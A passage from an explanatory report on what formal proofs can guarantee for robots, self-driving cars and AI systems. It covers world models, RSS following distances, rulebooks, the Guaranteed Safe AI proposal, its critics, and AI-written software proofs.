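An assumption is therefore safe only if it concerns something the robot can't influence, such as a power cut. The designer should make any other condition part of the task. Under `F open ∧ G ¬broken`, yanking succeeds 50% of the time and the gentle method 78%, and a broken drawer rightly counts as a failure.

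### What people leave unsaid

People also normally assume that anything an instruction doesn't mention will stay the same. Someone who asks for the cup to be put away expects the plates to stay on the counter and the other drawers to stay shut. Some students in the study by Greenman and colleagues likewise assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula mentioned a change. But in LTL, anything the formula does not constrain may change at any time, so a robot can satisfy `F stored ∧ G ¬near` and still sweep the plates onto the floor.

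A formula's meaning also depends on how the program records the run. The patrol formula by Tumova and colleagues includes `G(kitchen ⇒ X room)`, which sends the robot to the meeting room after every visit to the kitchen. They record labels only when something changes, so the formula works as long as no other label changes while the robot is in the kitchen. If a program recorded labels once a second, the same formula would require the robot to be in the meeting room one second after entering the kitchen.

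A single clause such as "nothing else may change" is too strict to cover all of a designer's unstated expectations. No robot could obey it literally, since the robot has to open a drawer and move itself across the room. The robot would also fail whenever the owner picked up a plate. Listing the permitted changes solves the first problem but not the second, which requires a proposition such as "the robot moved the plate". This is harder to detect than "the plate has moved" because the program must also work out who or what moved it.

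## What a proof about a physical system establishes

Suppose the formula for the cup expresses exactly what the owner wants, and every detector works. An engineer can then try to prove that the robot will satisfy the formula. Such a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the surroundings. The result holds only where the surroundings behave as the model describes.

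### Synthesis and verification

In formal synthesis, a program takes a world model and a formula and constructs a policy that is certain to satisfy the formula in that model. In formal verification, the program only checks an existing policy. Unlike a learner in an unknown MDP, the program doesn't have to discover the transitions by trial and error, because the engineer supplies them.

Tumova and colleagues describe the classical method of synthesis for a model with finitely many states and no randomness. The method turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, combines the automaton with the model, and searches the product for a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state. For a patrol, the path might take the robot from its dock into the hallway, and the loop might go through the kitchen and back to the hallway. The actions along the path and the loop are the robot's plan. If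 no such path exists, no plan can satisfy the formula in this model. Trial and error cannot establish that, because a robot that has failed for a month may not have tried a plan that works.

Verification commonly uses model checking. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all satisfy the formula or returns one that does not. Falsification, a weaker method, only searches for a violation, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

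The result can depend heavily on how the model treats people. For example, suppose a robot is in square 1 of a five-square kitchen aisle, at the closed end, and a person is in square 5. The proposition `near` is true if the two are in the same square or in neighbouring ones. If the person in the model never moves, the robot satisfies `G ¬near` by standing still. If the person may move one square per step, the model checker returns a three-step counterexample in which the person walks to square 2. The robot can't back away, so no policy can guarantee the formula. If the designer then adds the assumption that people always stop two squares short of a robot, standing still satisfies the formula again. All three results are correct for their models, but they don't show which model fits the owner's family.

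Tumova and colleagues report that when synthesis finds no policy, researchers have revised the formula, looked for the policy that violates it least, added assumptions or given the robot new skills. Adding an assumption is usually the least work, but the assumption can't be shown to be true by mathematics alone.

### The cost of checking every case

The number of cases grows quickly. The coarse kitchen model that was already too large for PAC learning has ten million states, and adding a second person raises this to ten billion. The formula also multiplies the number of states. Even with one person, the three-state automaton for `F stored ∧ G ¬near` and a five-minute clock with 301 values bring the total to about nine billion.

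With long formulas, the automaton can become the bigger problem, because in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the length of the formula. If the surroundings are uncertain, some formulas need another kind of automaton, whose size can grow double-exponentially. 2⁵ is 32, while 2 to the power of 2⁵ is about 4.3 billion. Tumova and colleagues add that Büchi automata are usually much smaller in practice than the worst case, and that simpler fragments of LTL avoid some of this growth.

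An STL planner can avoid listing states by treating the robot's movements as unknown numbers in an optimisation problem. "Eventually" then needs a yes-or-no variable for each moment at which the cup might arrive, or 301 for the cup task. If the movements and distances have a convenient mathematical form, a solver can find the best plan and confirm that it is best, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Replacing the yes-or-no variables with smooth approximations is much faster, but the solver may then miss a plan that exists.

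Another method proves safety for all positions at once. A control barrier function is a quantity h that is zero or positive exactly when the robot is safe, and that the robot can always keep from falling too fast. For the distance rule, let h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. In its simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If α = 1 per second and the person stands still, a robot 1.5 metres away has h = 1 and may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 0.6 metres it may approach at up to 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 metres it must stop. Under this condition h can't fall below its starting value times e^(−t), so it never becomes negative, however large the kitchen is.

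If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s when it is at the half-metre limit, the robot has to retreat at 1.5 m/s. A slower robot, or one with its back to a wall, can't do this, so h is not a valid barrier function for it. Tumova and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions for robots with limited motors as an open problem.

### A safe following distance

Road traffic provides a case where a short proof covers an important physical danger. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars developed at the company Mobileye. For a car that follows another in the same lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define a gap large enough that the rear car will not hit the front one, even in the worst case. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as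 hard as it can for its whole response time and then brakes no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration, b its guaranteed braking and B the front car's hardest braking.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². The gap then depends on the rear car's own braking:

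| | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 21.0 m | 21.0 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 60.5 m | 40.3 m |
| Less the front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |

Suppose the software assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and keeps a gap of 36.3 metres, but on a wet road they deliver only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the front one at 12.7 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes is false in this case.

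An assumption about the other car can fail too. If the front car runs into a parked lorry, its stopping distance is almost zero, and the safe gap at the weaker braking becomes 81.5 metres. A car that kept 56.5 metres could hit the wreck at about 14 m/s. More cautious values would cover more of these cases, but they make the car hard to drive in traffic. With a response time of 2 seconds instead of 1, the gap grows from 56.5 to 91 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it.

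Mistakes can also arise in matching the symbols to the cars, and checking the proof again would not reveal them. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) prints the formula correctly but describes *a* as the front car's acceleration instead of the rear car's. A programmer who followed this description would calculate a gap of 50.6 metres instead of 56.5 behind a lorry that can accelerate at only 1 m/s².

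The calculation can also start from the gap and find how hard the car must be able to brake. At 20 m/s, the two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a gap of 40 metres. Under the other assumptions, this is safe if the car can brake at 5.5 m/s² or more, which an engineer can test on a given road surface. Tumova and colleagues describe a similar method for an underwater robot. Currents are hard to predict, and too high an estimate can leave the robot without a plan, while too low an estimate can lead to catastrophic failure. The program therefore calculates the strongest disturbance under which the robot can still satisfy its formula, and an operator can decide whether the sea is calm enough.

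### Responsibility for a collision

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the car will never be in one, because no rule for one car can stop another from driving into it. If two cars collide, the one that did not respond properly is responsible under RSS.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same-direction rule within a formal model of two cars, along with a second rule for cars driving towards each other in one lane. In the second case both drivers have to brake, and the safe distance allows for each driver's response time. With the figures above and braking of 4 m/s² for both cars, this distance is 2 × 81.5 = 163 metres. The proofs treat the two cases separately, assuming that a car has to stop completely before it changes between forward and reverse.

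The household robot could use the same idea in the closed aisle. The owner could require it to be stationary whenever someone is within half a metre, instead of requiring that nobody come near it. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 0.7 seconds and 22.5 centimetres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 metres in that time, so the robot has to begin responding when the person is about 1.78 metres away. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance is 2.83 metres. If the designer only allowed for walking speed, the child could reach the robot before it had stopped.

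### Traffic law as formulas

Following distance is unusually easy to formalise because the law on it is close to physics. German road law says that a driver should normally be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues translated this and other motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020, and did the same for intersections in 2022. In simplified form, the rule is

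`G((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) ⇒ safe_gap)`

The condition about cutting in gives a driver time to restore the gap after another car moves into it. The statute doesn't specify how many seconds the driver has, so whoever writes the formula has to choose the number.

Other legal terms are much harder to formalise. The same law forbids braking hard without a compelling reason and holding up traffic by driving slowly without good reason. It also requires constant caution and mutual consideration. A program can measure how hard a car brakes and compare this with the braking of the car in front. But a compelling reason might be a ball rolling into the road or a passenger who has stopped breathing, and nobody can list all such reasons in advance. Any formula will be stricter than the law in some situations and more lenient in others.

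Drivers also follow rules that are not in any statute. Mobileye slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, give examples such as not cutting off other drivers, and call these rules "Flexible, culturally dependent". RSS turns some of them into formulas with adjustable numbers. This makes disagreements about the rules explicit, but a regulator or manufacturer still has to choose the numbers.

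### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in a car's path. The car should swerve into the next lane if this causes no other collision, even if swerving breaks a rule about lane markings. The formula `G ¬crash ∧ G in_lane` can't express this preference, because swerving and crashing both violate it.

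Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for such cases in 2019. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory obeys the rule, and the designer ranks some rules above others. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose swerving takes the car 1.5 metres over the line, while staying in lane means hitting the object at 8 m/s. If the collision rule ranks above the lane rule, swerving is better, whatever units the two scores use.

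For the household robot, ranking the distance rule above delivery would prevent the trade described at the start, where a fast delivery made up for two seconds too close to a person. But a strict ranking can produce absurd choices. If the distance rule ranks above the rule against spills, the robot has to drop a pan of hot oil rather than come one millimetre too close to a person. If the designer doesn't rank the two rules, neither trajectory is better and the robot needs some other way to choose. A rulebook removes the need for numerical weights, but the designer still has to decide which rules matter more and how much a small violation of an important rule should count.

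### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a household robot. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation

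Other people must be able to audit the verifier's result. It doesn't matter how developers trained the AI system, because the verifier may check the system's outputs instead of its internal workings. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because the testers may miss a failure and conditions may change. An automated car that has driven a million miles safely may do worse once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This is good evidence for the value of models but weaker evidence for the value of proofs,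 because bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and inspections.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they could support. The kitchen examples are this report's own.

| Level | World model | Possible version for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A policy that copies demonstrations |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera frames |
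| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people | A network that proposes equations for how cups slide and fall |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations for the robot, drawers and people, checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A model of the drawer derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the program never requests more than 20 newtons of grip |

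The last row is achievable because it concerns only what the program outputs. Proving it does not show that the gripper will move as commanded. A separate scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. A formula for the cup that uses learned detectors for `stored` and `near` would be at level 4, which combines logic with neural networks that connect human concepts to physical states. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

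The proposal doesn't require a perfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to satisfy a specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 300 steps of the cup task, an ε of one in 1,000 guarantees only a 74% probability of success. Guaranteeing 99% needs an ε of about one in 30,000. For a rule that covers 30 days at one step per second, the same guarantee needs an ε of about one in 260 million. The evidence for ε has to come from outside the proof.

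Because human behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of behaviours, with a proof that covers each one. The closed aisle shows that this set is hard to choose. If it includes everything a person could do, there may be no safe policy, but if the designer leaves out a behaviour, a person may do something the proof would not cover.

### Objections to the world model

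Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but this check proved nothing about the physical landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

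Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a suitable model, researchers would need data about the body's initial state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain required 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would require about 1.4 million petabytes. Even with a proof about a machine, the buyer would still have to check that the machine delivered was the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

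Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark had proposed provably safe systems, replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design new ones so that proofs are possible. Nor, he argued, does a proof have to simulate everything. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

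The total energy of a weight on a spring, E = ½mv² + ½kx², changes at the rate v(m dv/dt + kx), which is zero because the spring's force is −kx. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from the centre. If k is 100 newtons per metre and a 1 kg weight starts at rest 5 centimetres from the centre, it will always stay within 5 centimetres of the centre. A barrier function works in much the same way.

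This short proof is a good reply to the claim that a proof requires years of simulation. But if someone pushes the weight at 0.5 m/s as it starts, it will swing out to 7.1 centimetres. The proof works because the model excludes such pushes, which is much easier to do for a sealed machine than for a robot in a family kitchen.

Omohundro also argued that the known laws of physics accurately predict everything relevant to everyday life. Critics answered that engineers can't calculate most everyday events from those laws. They use different approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and usually fit them to experiments. Tumova and colleagues give a small example of the problem. They planned how a robot should push a free-floating object through several regions, using a simple model of the impact with an allowance for error. When they ran the plan on a laboratory platform, the robot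 still had to replan and correct its movements.

Part of the disagreement is about what to prove. Another participant in the debate pointed out that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving arbitrary DNA safe, whereas some proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The narrower proof doesn't require a model of the human body, but it gives no protection against unlisted pathogens.

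Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof which depends on a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time studying what could go wrong and why. He also considers large neural networks far too big for current verification tools, and warns that a proof can be irrelevant if it treats their rounded numbers as exact.

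Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The example of following distance supports them. The proof replaces the question of whether a car will hit the one in front with easier questions about braking and response time, which engineers can measure separately, including on wet roads and with worn tyres. For a specification such as "never harm anyone", however, the new question is whether the model includes every way a person could come to harm, and that is no easier than the original one.

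They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a model good enough for carrying out a plan could be much too poor for a safety proof. A plan has to work only once, and the agent can correct its mistakes along the way, but a safety proof has to cover everything the agent might do, including irreversible actions.

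### What cheaper proofs change

Since this debate, proofs about software have come to take much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the new proofs total about 180 million lines.

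Many of the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed random inputs to a library and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software turned each test into a formal statement, and that Claude proved no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. Random testing could not show this because it could never try every such input. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

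Proofs suit language models because mistakes in them are easy to catch. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, since a small, trustworthy proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. A program can therefore accept a proof from an AI system that nobody trusts. Omohundro wanted to use this for safety by having infrastructure refuse an AI system's request unless it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules.

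No such checker exists for the other two components. Specifying what a program should do takes more work than ruling out crashes, because a specification that rules out crashes applies to almost any program. Claude could prove that the Linux kernel's compression code follows its published standard only because people had already written one. Language models can draft specifications too, as they do for robots, but somebody has to confirm that the draft matches what the user wanted.

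Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same shift at their verification company. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 formalised the code of a software toolkit and produced 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a model that misunderstands the code can write a wrong specification and then prove it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the method but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

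The world model was also unusually easy to obtain in Anthropic's project, because the proofs concern code for RISC-V chips, whose designers publish exact rules for what each instruction does. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are more common but notably harder to model. Manufacturers build both kinds of chip to follow a written description. No such description exists for the kitchen floor or the owner's children, so a model of them has to come from measurements.

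AI can also help write world models by proposing equations, fitting them to data and searching for situations in which they fail. This will probably make the models less work to write. Showing that a model is accurate still takes physical experiments, which faster proofs don't speed up.

Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for the household robot's control software. Today, an AI system could plausibly prove that the program sends a stop command within 0.2 seconds whenever the estimated distance to a person falls below 1.78 metres. An engineer would still have to measure how quickly the robot stops on a wet floor, how often its distance estimate is wrong, and how fast people move in that kitchen.
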